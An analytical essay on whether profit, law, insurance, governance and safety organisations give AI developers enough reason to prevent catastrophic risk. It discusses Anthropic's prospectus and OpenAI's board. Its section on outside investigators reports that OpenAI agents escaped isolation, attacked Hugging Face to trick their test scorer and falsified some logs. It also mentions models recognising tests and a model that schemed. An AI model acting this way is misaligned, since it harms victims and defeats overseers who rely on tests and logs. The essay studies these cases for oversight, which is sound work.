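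China's government doesn't have to win competitive elections and can act against companies quickly. Just Security's essay describes a crackdown from 2020 to 2023 that cost Chinese technology companies trillions of dollars in market value. But the government's 2023 rules for generative AI require services open to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass security assessments if they could influence public opinion, which reflects the Communist Party's own fears. The government also softened the draft rules before adopting them, exempting systems that companies develop but don't offer to the public. Without competitive elections, Chinese leaders can ignore residents who object to a nearby data centre, but they still worry about falling behind the United States.

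### When concern becomes law

Visible harm can push politicians to pass a law that had stalled. In 1962 a bill to tighten American drug regulation was stuck in Congress when the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly abroad, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress passed the bill unanimously that October. The crisis helped to pass a bill that had already been written, and its best-known provision required companies to prove that their drugs worked, even though the problem with thalidomide was safety. Wiblin wants people to draft AI legislation now so that it is ready if a crisis comes. He thinks overcoming Trump's veto will take another event at least as shocking as those of 2026.

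A law also needs persistent supporters or mild opposition. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same legislator, Scott Wiener, that Anthropic had endorsed. It mostly requires developers to publish their plans and report incidents. It was easier to enact because it imposed much less on the companies.

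Politicians are most willing to impose a costly limit when rivals can't profit from it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, whose damage would be global and last for decades. The US Senate approved it by 83 votes to none. Americans expected more skin cancer if the ozone layer thinned, and the chemical company DuPont could hope to sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so manufacturers had less to gain by moving there.

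A government that limits its most capable AI models has no such substitute to offer and may expect a rival to build them instead. Politicians can more easily agree on measures that burden the rival. Wiblin expects support in both American parties for tighter controls on chip exports to China and for requiring developers to protect their models from Chinese spies.

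## When does profit favour safety?

An AI developer with no regulator and no rival would still spend something on safety. Its customers would use its agents less if the agents destroyed their work, people it harmed could sue, and a scandal would make it harder to hire staff and borrow money. The developer would therefore buy any safety measure that saved it more than the measure cost.

Developers have a commercial reason to fix many ordinary faults, because they don't want customers to read about their products failing. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the databases and backups of a firm called PocketOS Software in nine seconds. The firm's founder described the incident publicly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

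Dario Amodei thinks the commercial case for safety goes much further. He told Fortune, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster. If so, a developer that cares only about sales will help prevent a loss of control. But customers can judge only whether a model obeys them in daily use. A model could obey for years and still be dangerous in a situation no customer has put it in.

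### A company can't lose more than it owns

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) analysed what happens when a firm can cause more harm than it can pay for. Let *x* be the amount the firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* the harm an accident would do. Society does best if the firm chooses the *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for any harm it causes, but if its assets, *y*, are less than *L*, it can lose only *y*. A firm minimising its expected cost therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* and spends too little on care. In one of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with $100 million decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

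Suppose a safety measure reduces the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth $10 billion to society, but only $1 billion to a developer with $1 trillion at stake, including its future profits. If it costs $4 billion, the developer won't buy it, although society would gain a net $6 billion. A $1 trillion stake is realistic for a leading developer. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

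The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the measure reduces the chance of disaster from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Under strict liability, the developer's expected damages fall from $10 billion to $9 billion. Under negligence, they fall from $10 billion to nothing if courts accept the measure as reasonable care, so the developer would pay $4 billion for it. However, courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable care, and there is no settled list of precautions for a frontier model. The developer would also not be liable for the remaining 0.9 per cent chance of disaster, which costs society $90 billion on average, so it might build a system whose expected harm exceeds its benefits. And if a disaster would ruin the company even without a lawsuit, avoiding damages is worth much less to it.

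Shavell considers making a parent company responsible for its subsidiary, sending careless managers to prison and regulating safety directly. Lawmakers could also require firms to own a minimum amount of assets before they do anything dangerous, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can keep out firms whose activity is worthwhile. No company owns $10 trillion, so requiring developers to own assets worth as much as the damage they could cause would ban the most dangerous systems.

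In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, so that developers pay before a catastrophe happens. If one in a hundred such incidents would have done $10 trillion of harm, the developer would owe $100 billion for each, which a company worth $1 trillion could pay. However, courts would have to estimate the odds, and American law usually reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The proposal also depends on a small incident happening before a catastrophe does.

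### Two equilibria

If companies already pay for the safety that benefits them, a charity might waste its money by paying for more of it. A September 2026 account for people who fund and do AI safety work explains this with two equilibria, which are levels that safety spending tends to return to after a disturbance.

Commercial interests can determine the total spent on some kinds of safety work. Suppose a company would profit from spending $100 million on keeping its agents inside their test environments. If a charity pays for $20 million of this work, the company needs to spend only $80 million. The total is still $100 million, and the charity has in effect given the company $20 million. If the charity instead spends its $20 million on something the company has no use for, such as ways of verifying an international treaty, the total spent on safety rises to $120 million.

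The other equilibrium depends on how worried people are. A frightening incident makes companies, governments and the public take the risk more seriously, so safety spending rises, incidents become rarer and the worry fades. The main example is OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July, after which companies saw stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security. On this view, a charity that helps prevent small incidents also removes the warnings that would have made others act.

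On this account, charities should pay for work that companies won't do, such as ambitious alignment research, treaty verification and political advocacy. It even suggests that preventing small, public incidents could be slightly harmful while AI is still too weak to take over, because a bad scare might produce a treaty. Once AI is strong enough, the next failure might be a takeover instead of a warning. Safety work inside companies can still be useful, since people who care about the danger may stop their employer from hiding a fault instead of fixing it.

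The commercial half of the argument is persuasive when the charity and the company would do identical work. But published research can make safety cheaper. If a new method halves the price of monitoring an agent, a company may monitor three times as many and spend more in total. Other developers can use the method too, including those that would have spent nothing. A company may also not pay for research until the problem affects sales. If the research takes five years, a charity that started early has not duplicated the company's work.

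The part of the argument about worry is much weaker, because it rests largely on one incident and nobody has measured how fast the worry fades. Small incidents can reassure people, since each one is eventually contained. They also hurt victims who never agreed to serve as a warning. Most seriously, people react to the incidents they hear about, so a company can calm them by hiding incidents as well as by preventing them.

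### Lawsuits

Families are already suing AI developers, alleging that chatbots encouraged suicides and murders, and authors have sued over the use of their books for training. Insurers that specialise in AI put the biggest companies' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, though these insurers also sell the cover and so have a reason to estimate high. A 1996 US federal law shields websites from most claims over what their users post, but it may give AI companies less protection because their models help to write the content.

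Lawsuits can lead a company to give up part of its business because of a danger. In November 2025 the chatbot company Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, after several families had sued over harm to their children. The lawsuits were not the only reason, since politicians were also threatening to legislate.

Legal settlements and penalties are still small compared with the value of a frontier developer. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, which is less than 0.1 per cent of its market value after it went public. Under California's SB 53, the state can seek at most $1 million for each violation.

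Suing over an autonomous agent may be harder than suing over a chatbot. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, considers the Hugging Face attack and says a typical cyber policy would probably cover the victim, whether the intruder was a person or a program. The cyber policy of the company that ran the agents is less likely to cover that company. Its professional liability policy might pay, but usually only if somebody alleges that the company itself did something wrong, which is hard to establish when the agents acted without instructions.

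### Why insurers are backing away

An insurer that has to pay for a company's accidents has its own reason to demand care. Underwriters of AI policies often simulate a model's errors before they set a price, which amounts to an audit. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* recommends that underwriters also ask who is accountable for each autonomous system and what stops it from reaching data outside its task. Companies with poor answers might pay higher premiums or lose their cover.

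In Shavell's model, compulsory full insurance leads a firm to take the right amount of care if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. If the insurer can't, the premium is the same however the firm behaves, and the firm takes no care at all. Insurers can check an AI company's passwords and access controls, but they would find it much harder to check how a model will behave in a new situation.

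Voluntary insurance is also less attractive to those whose possible liability exceeds their assets. A person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay. He may reasonably buy no insurance, and a developer that could be liable for $10 trillion in harm has even less reason to insure against all of it.

Insurers are often reluctant to cover AI risks. In January 2026 the body that drafts standard American policies issued an optional clause, CG 40 47, which excludes injuries and damage caused by generative AI from a company's general liability cover. Some large insurers have sought permission to exclude every AI-related claim from policies for directors and professionals. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Jergler (2026) found the trend continuing in July. Cyber insurers, by contrast,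 now often cover AI explicitly, but Infosecurity Magazine warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

The main obstacle to insuring AI is that one faulty model can harm thousands of customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's mistake. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for model errors. It would take 200,000 policies of that size to cover a $10 trillion disaster. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

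Some people in the AI industry want the US government to cover the largest losses. If it did so without inspecting developers or charging them according to their risk, they would have less reason to be careful. America's nuclear industry has a better way of sharing losses. Since 1975, every reactor owner has had to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant owner's insurance covers. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the owners also set up their own inspectorate. Joseph Rees, who studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), concluded that the inspectorate worked partly because each owner knew that an accident at anyone's plant could ruin them all, and partly because the federal regulator backed it.

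AI developers share some of this fear. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could cause a public backlash and new rules that would hurt Anthropic's business (quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Anthropic therefore has a selfish reason to want its competitors to be careful.

### What Anthropic told its investors

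Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages are about risks. The company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. In a draft that reached reporters in September, it also acknowledged that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which limits what the tests show. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders who later lose money and claim they weren't warned. The warnings are evidence that Anthropic recognises the danger, but they don't commit it to any restraint.

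Other passages show why restraint would be expensive. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that the company told investors its success depends on continuing to build the most capable models. The company had also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, which is roughly 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Most of its income depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The company held over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could afford a short delay, but one lasting years would be harder to fund.

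Investors learned much less about spending on safety. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the September draft called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, but gave no figure. Anthropic had said separately that about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. That figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic argues that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, a paradox that The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* finds throughout the prospectus.

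On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as promising much less. In his view, Anthropic will let independent evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks its business plan relies on AI that improves itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without such AI.

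Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to hurry. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its board must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake chooses most of the directors, and a single share held by the seven founders carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that public investors have no say in running the company.

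Investors can still sell their shares, and the people who run Anthropic would lose money if the price fell. Its employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares and each founder more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026). If postponing a model reduced the share price by 10 per cent, the employees would lose about $23 billion and each founder at least $2 billion. The founders can also dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, which has not yet been tested in public.

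Investors sometimes have a financial reason to favour safety. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), said the more immediate question about misbehaving models was whether they would stop the company from growing. An investor with that concern wants Anthropic to fix faults that alarm customers or regulators. The same investor has no financial reason to consider extinction, because it would make every investment worthless. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would then perform identically.

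If an AI disaster short of extinction damaged the economy, a pension fund with 1 per cent of every listed company would lose money across its holdings, so it has more reason to want caution than an investor who owns only Anthropic. But the founders could outvote it.

### Ozone and tobacco

DuPont, which could hope to sell substitutes under the Montreal Protocol, had earlier opposed limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. In the 1970s it was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, and it looked for substitutes. It also helped to lead the industry's campaign against regulation, and it largely stopped looking for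 substitutes around 1980, when strict rules began to look unlikely.

Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and the following year DuPont supported international limits on CFCs. But in early March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop producing them. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would phase them out.

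In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe explain that a ban on CFCs came to appeal to DuPont because CFCs were cheap and not very profitable, and the substitutes would sell for more. But few customers would have bought the substitutes while CFCs were legal, so business interest helped only once governments were ready to act. An AI developer with unusually good safeguards could similarly profit from a law that required every developer to have them. It would gain much less from a law that limited how capable its models could be.

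Cigarette companies had no safe substitute to sell. In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, their executives met in New York to plan a response. The next month they published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in hundreds of newspapers. In it they called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to fund research. In private, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote in 1963 that nicotine was addictive, and a 1969 company memo contained the line "doubt is our product". In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive.

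The harm fell on the companies' own customers rather than on outsiders, but those customers failed to punish the companies because cancer takes decades to appear, smoking was hard to give up and the companies spread doubt about the evidence. The law was slow too. Smokers first sued in 1954, but for about forty years no cigarette company paid damages to a smoker. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the industry had deceived the public for half a century.

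Liability made the secrecy worse. *The Cigarette Papers* (Glantz and colleagues, 1996), based on leaked documents from Brown & Williamson, describes how the company's lawyers steered research and tried to keep damaging results out of court. If a firm is liable only for dangers it knew about, it has a reason not to look for more. AI developers could do the same, since they hold most of the evidence about their models. So far, leading developers have published many embarrassing findings, and Anthropic's prospectus is almost the opposite of the *Frank Statement*. But tobacco companies started hiding evidence when it threatened their main product, and no AI developer has yet had to publish a finding that would end its business.

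### Which AI risks does profit cover?

Profit gives companies a strong reason to prevent harms that quickly reach paying customers, but much less reason to prevent harms that are rare, delayed or larger than the company could pay for.

| Risk | Who bears most of the loss | What profit pays for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents that delete files or ignore instructions | Customers | Most of the prevention, because customers notice and leave |
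| Chatbots that harm vulnerable users | Users and their families | Some prevention, especially after lawsuits |
| Agents that break into other companies | Companies that can sue and complain to governments | Monitoring and security, at least while people remember the last incident |
| Help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks | The public | Prevention only up to the value of the company |
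| Loss of control | Everyone | Control of the faults that disrupt business now |
| Concentration of power | Citizens and competitors | Nothing, because the company may be the one that gains |

Fixing faults that matter to customers can also help prevent loss of control, since monitoring that catches an agent stealing passwords might also catch one trying to escape. But it can also make the danger harder to see. If a developer trains a model until it stops misbehaving in tests, the model may have become safe or may have learned to recognise the tests. Customers would be equally satisfied either way, so a developer that cares only about sales has little reason to pay for research that could distinguish the two.

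## Have safety-focused organisations reduced the risk or added to it?

Independent safety organisations can do research that developers have little commercial reason to fund. Finding a dangerous fault is part of their researchers' job. The organisations have no model to sell, so they don't lose revenue if the finding delays a release, as a developer might. Many of their researchers also know frontier models well, often because they used to work for a developer.

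OpenAI and Anthropic started with a safety mission and considerable expertise, but they also have models to sell. Their history is the best evidence of what happens when people worried about AI risk build AI themselves.

### Who pays and who hires

AI safety has few large funders. The best known, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Landau-Taylor, it directed about $15 million to small AI policy groups in 2024. The groups it funds might struggle to find another funder if they lost it, so they have a reason to agree with it about which dangers matter. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021, which gave a leading safety donor a financial interest in an AI developer.

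Anthropic's own money may soon matter more. The company has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, and its founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). November's share sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may still have to issue (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). At that valuation, 5 per cent of the stock is worth $75 billion. If only 1 per cent of the fund went to AI safety, that would be $750 million, or fifty times what Open Philanthropy gave those policy groups in 2024. The fund's shares carry no votes, so the fund can't steer Anthropic. But a safety group that lived on the fund's grants would lose money if Anthropic's share price fell, so it might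 hesitate to campaign for a pause.

Safety researchers also need developers' permission to study models before release. A tester who embarrasses a company may not get access to its next model.

Staff also move between the two sides. In 2025 Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Such moves spread expertise, but a young researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to soften any criticism of it.

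Prestige biases researchers in the other direction, towards exaggerating the danger, because people pay more attention to someone who studies extinction if they think extinction is near. An institute that found AI harmless would also have to close. This bias doesn't cancel the others, because a researcher can exaggerate the danger of AI in general while going easy on one company. That combination suits a developer that justifies its existence by arguing that AI is too dangerous to leave to anyone else.

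Good character does little to protect against these biases. Landau-Taylor recalls that many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers, once believed they were unusually willing to act for all humanity. They became more modest after the police arrested Sam Bankman-Fried, their second-largest donor, for fraud in 2022.

### Did people who feared AI create the AI industry?

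Landau-Taylor's main charge is that safety campaigners spent two decades bringing about what they feared. He argues that their warnings inspired some people to try to build superintelligence, and that campaigners and their donors then supplied AI companies with early money, board members and recruits. He writes that AI company leaders could speak and recruit at effective altruist conferences from 2015, and that this became controversial only around 2022.

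He also says people saw it coming. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the rationalists, a community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, whether their warnings might inspire people to speed up AI. One of them ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. By Landau-Taylor's account, both agreed that it was plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would be greater. Nobody else has confirmed the conversation, but his claims about money and people are easier to check:

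| Landau-Taylor's claim | What the record shows |
| --- | --- |
| Rationalists provided DeepMind's early funding | Partly true. Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and Jaan Tallinn, who funds AI safety work, invested early. DeepMind's founders met Thiel through the institute's 2010 conference. Other early investors had no such links. |
| Yudkowsky's ideas and a safety conference inspired OpenAI | Largely true. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever attended the conference in January 2015 and co-founded OpenAI that December. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky "was critical in the decision to start openai". |
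| Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined the board | True. The grant was almost a quarter of the roughly $130 million in donations that OpenAI's non-profit says it received. |
| Karnofsky's wife and his roommate founded Anthropic | Incomplete. Daniela and Dario Amodei had five co-founders. |
| Bankman-Fried's company FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic | True. It did so in 2022, and FTX's bankruptcy administrators later sold the shares. |
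| Karnofsky and his wife control Anthropic | False today. Daniela Amodei has one of seven votes in the founders' company, according to Financial Express, and a trust elects most of the board. |
| Helen Toner, Karnofsky's successor on OpenAI's board, may have started the attempt to remove Altman | Doubtful. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had considered it for at least a year, and he wrote the memo that set out the case. |

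Most of the facts are right, but it is harder to say how much they mattered. Google started its own deep learning team in 2011, academics in Toronto made the breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. None of this depended on safety campaigners. Open Philanthropy's $30 million also looks small next to the $1 billion Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. But early money matters more than its size suggests, because few investors in 2010 would back a company that hoped to build general intelligence.

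The case that safety-focused organisations have added to the risk is strongest for ChatGPT. Google had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but held it back, partly because its executives feared for the company's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google and others rushed to catch up. Google, an ordinary company, had therefore shown more restraint than OpenAI, which had a safety mission. But somebody would have released such a product eventually, and nobody knows whether OpenAI brought the race forward by months or by years.

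### OpenAI's board and the attempt to remove Altman

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. The founders announced OpenAI with $1 billion in pledges, most of which never arrived. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project with similar values that came close to building general AI first, but it has never done so. A year later it took on investors, the first of whom could earn up to 100 times their money.

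The non-profit's board still controlled the company, and investors had no vote. On 17 November 2023 four of its six directors, including Sutskever and Toner, dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Sutskever changed sides, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and another of the four directors lost their seats.

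Landau-Taylor treats this as a failed coup by safety campaigners. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, among other complaints. A law firm hired by OpenAI to review the events concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development hadn't caused the dismissal. The episode shows that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive gives a board little power if the staff and the main investor can take the work elsewhere. But it doesn't show how an attempt to stop a dangerous model would end, because the board wasn't trying to do that.

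In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the non-profit would have lost control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Since October 2025 OpenAI has been a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit appoints the corporation's board, and a committee of the non-profit can halt the release of a model. Directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. However, the non-profit received about 26 per cent of the shares, so it too would lose money if a release were delayed for long.

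Musk sued to undo the conversion and remove Altman. In May 2026 a jury found that he had filed too late, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose.

### Anthropic from caution to the lead

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022 but used it for research and didn't release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT had made chatbots famous. Anthropic said at the time that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Its decision to give up a chance to be first is one of the clearest cases of restraint by any developer.

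This didn't last. By March 2024 Anthropic was advertising a model that beat OpenAI's best on common tests, and in October 2026 thezvi thought its newest model was clearly the best available. Its record since then is mixed, because this year it weakened its scaling policy but also refused the Pentagon's terms.

Anthropic designed its governance to avoid OpenAI's troubles, but the trust that is supposed to protect the mission has less power than it seems to. The Tech Portal counts four of the seven directors as the trust's choices. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors and shareholders elect three, and the founders hold most of the shareholder votes. The trust nominates the seventh director but needs the agreement of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. If the founders and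 the trustees disagreed about delaying a model, each side could count on three votes, and the seventh director could break the tie.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust also cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly. It would have to replace directors until the board dismissed him. Even then, the staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did.

The people in charge of safety mostly come from other fields. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. thezvi considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A pharmaceutical executive knows what it is like to hold back a product until tests are complete,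 but he would depend on Anthropic's staff to explain a model's test results.

### Does a careful developer do more good at the frontier?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that careful people have to build advanced AI to make it safe. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it must be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Anthropic is betting that powerful AI is coming anyway and that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. There, it argues, they can study the most capable models, show other companies what is practical and advise governments from experience. On the day Anthropic went public, its CEO, Dario Amodei, said in a message that the money "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

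Whether a careful developer reduces the risk by joining the race depends on how much the extra competition speeds it up. Suppose that a careless developer would otherwise build the first very powerful AI, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If a careful newcomer has an even chance of building it first, with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the average risk falls to 15 per cent. But if the extra competition raises both developers' risks by a third, the average returns to 20 per cent, and any larger increase means that the newcomer has made disaster more likely.

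Nobody has measured the effect of safety-focused organisations on AI risk, and their founders are poor judges of it. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they didn't trust Google. The Amodeis left OpenAI to start Anthropic, Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each founder had some reason to think the existing companies weren't good enough, and each added another competitor. Founders can sincerely believe they are doing good and still be wrong. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" really believe their work is for the good of humanity.

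The defence is a better argument for staying in AI development than for joining it. Once several developers have nearly equal capabilities, the pressure on the rest would ease only slightly if one careful company left. A company that helped create this situation can't take much credit for it, but it may still be right to stay.

### What outside investigators have found

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read some of more than a thousand unedited records of what the agents had thought and done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that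 should have been isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

The investigators also found that the agents apparently attacked mainly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it, and only secondarily to steal the answers. Many of the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. In about 7 per cent of the records the investigators checked, the agents had falsified parts, though only on a small scale. Such falsification could mislead people who supervise AI by reading its logs.

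The terms of the investigation favoured independence in some ways. METR took no payment, and the investigators could publish the conditions they worked under. But OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The investigators said that, apart from any removals they disclosed, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They looked mostly at one week in July and did not cover earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

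According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to have much more access, so that they can run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could then test what caused the misconduct instead of only describing it.

Government institutes have found faults too. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found a way for an attacker to take over computers that its ChatGPT Agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weakness within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that it had redesigned its safeguards after testers from Britain's AI Security Institute found ways around them.

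Outside testing has also affected a model's release. In 2025 Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to use it inside or outside the company, because the model schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. Two independent groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, also helped change California law by co-sponsoring SB 53.

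In the cases that involved a model, only the developer could act on the finding. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the METR and Redwood assessment informed its analysis, but nobody could have forced OpenAI to consider it. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, can demand evidence by law. It can't impose changes, but the transport secretary must answer its recommendations within 90 days. Until AI investigators have the same right to evidence, and a regulator that has to reply to them, developers' goodwill will still matter.

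### Can safety research raise the total risk?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, offer a philosophical argument that it can. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. If somebody hands her chalk when she is four feet up, she will climb higher and fall further. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A serious failure will happen sooner or later.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
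3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that nobody should work on AI safety. If each generation of AI has a 50 per cent chance of a serious failure, the first failure comes, on average, in the second generation. Safety work that cuts the chance to 20 per cent delays the first failure to the fifth, on average, when the damage could be far greater.

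The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and consider several replies. The first, an optimist's, is that failure isn't certain because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. The philosophers answer that fallible people have to carry out every safeguard, and that near-perfect safety requires far more precision than destruction does. A second reply is to limit the damage when a failure happens. A third is that people may learn from the first failure, or that AI may do enough good in the meantime to outweigh it.

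The argument depends heavily on the first premise. Cutting each generation's chance of failure from 50 to 20 per cent raises the chance of no failure over four generations from 6 to 41 per cent. If people then stopped making AI more powerful, they would keep that gain. The argument also doesn't apply to a limit on how powerful AI may become, because such a limit doesn't help anyone make AI more powerful.

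A more practical worry is that safety research makes AI more useful and so more profitable to develop. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, published a way of training AI from human preferences. People compare two examples of a system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the system is trained towards behaviour that the second model rates highly. The researchers wanted to teach AI goals that are hard to write down. Five years later OpenAI used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

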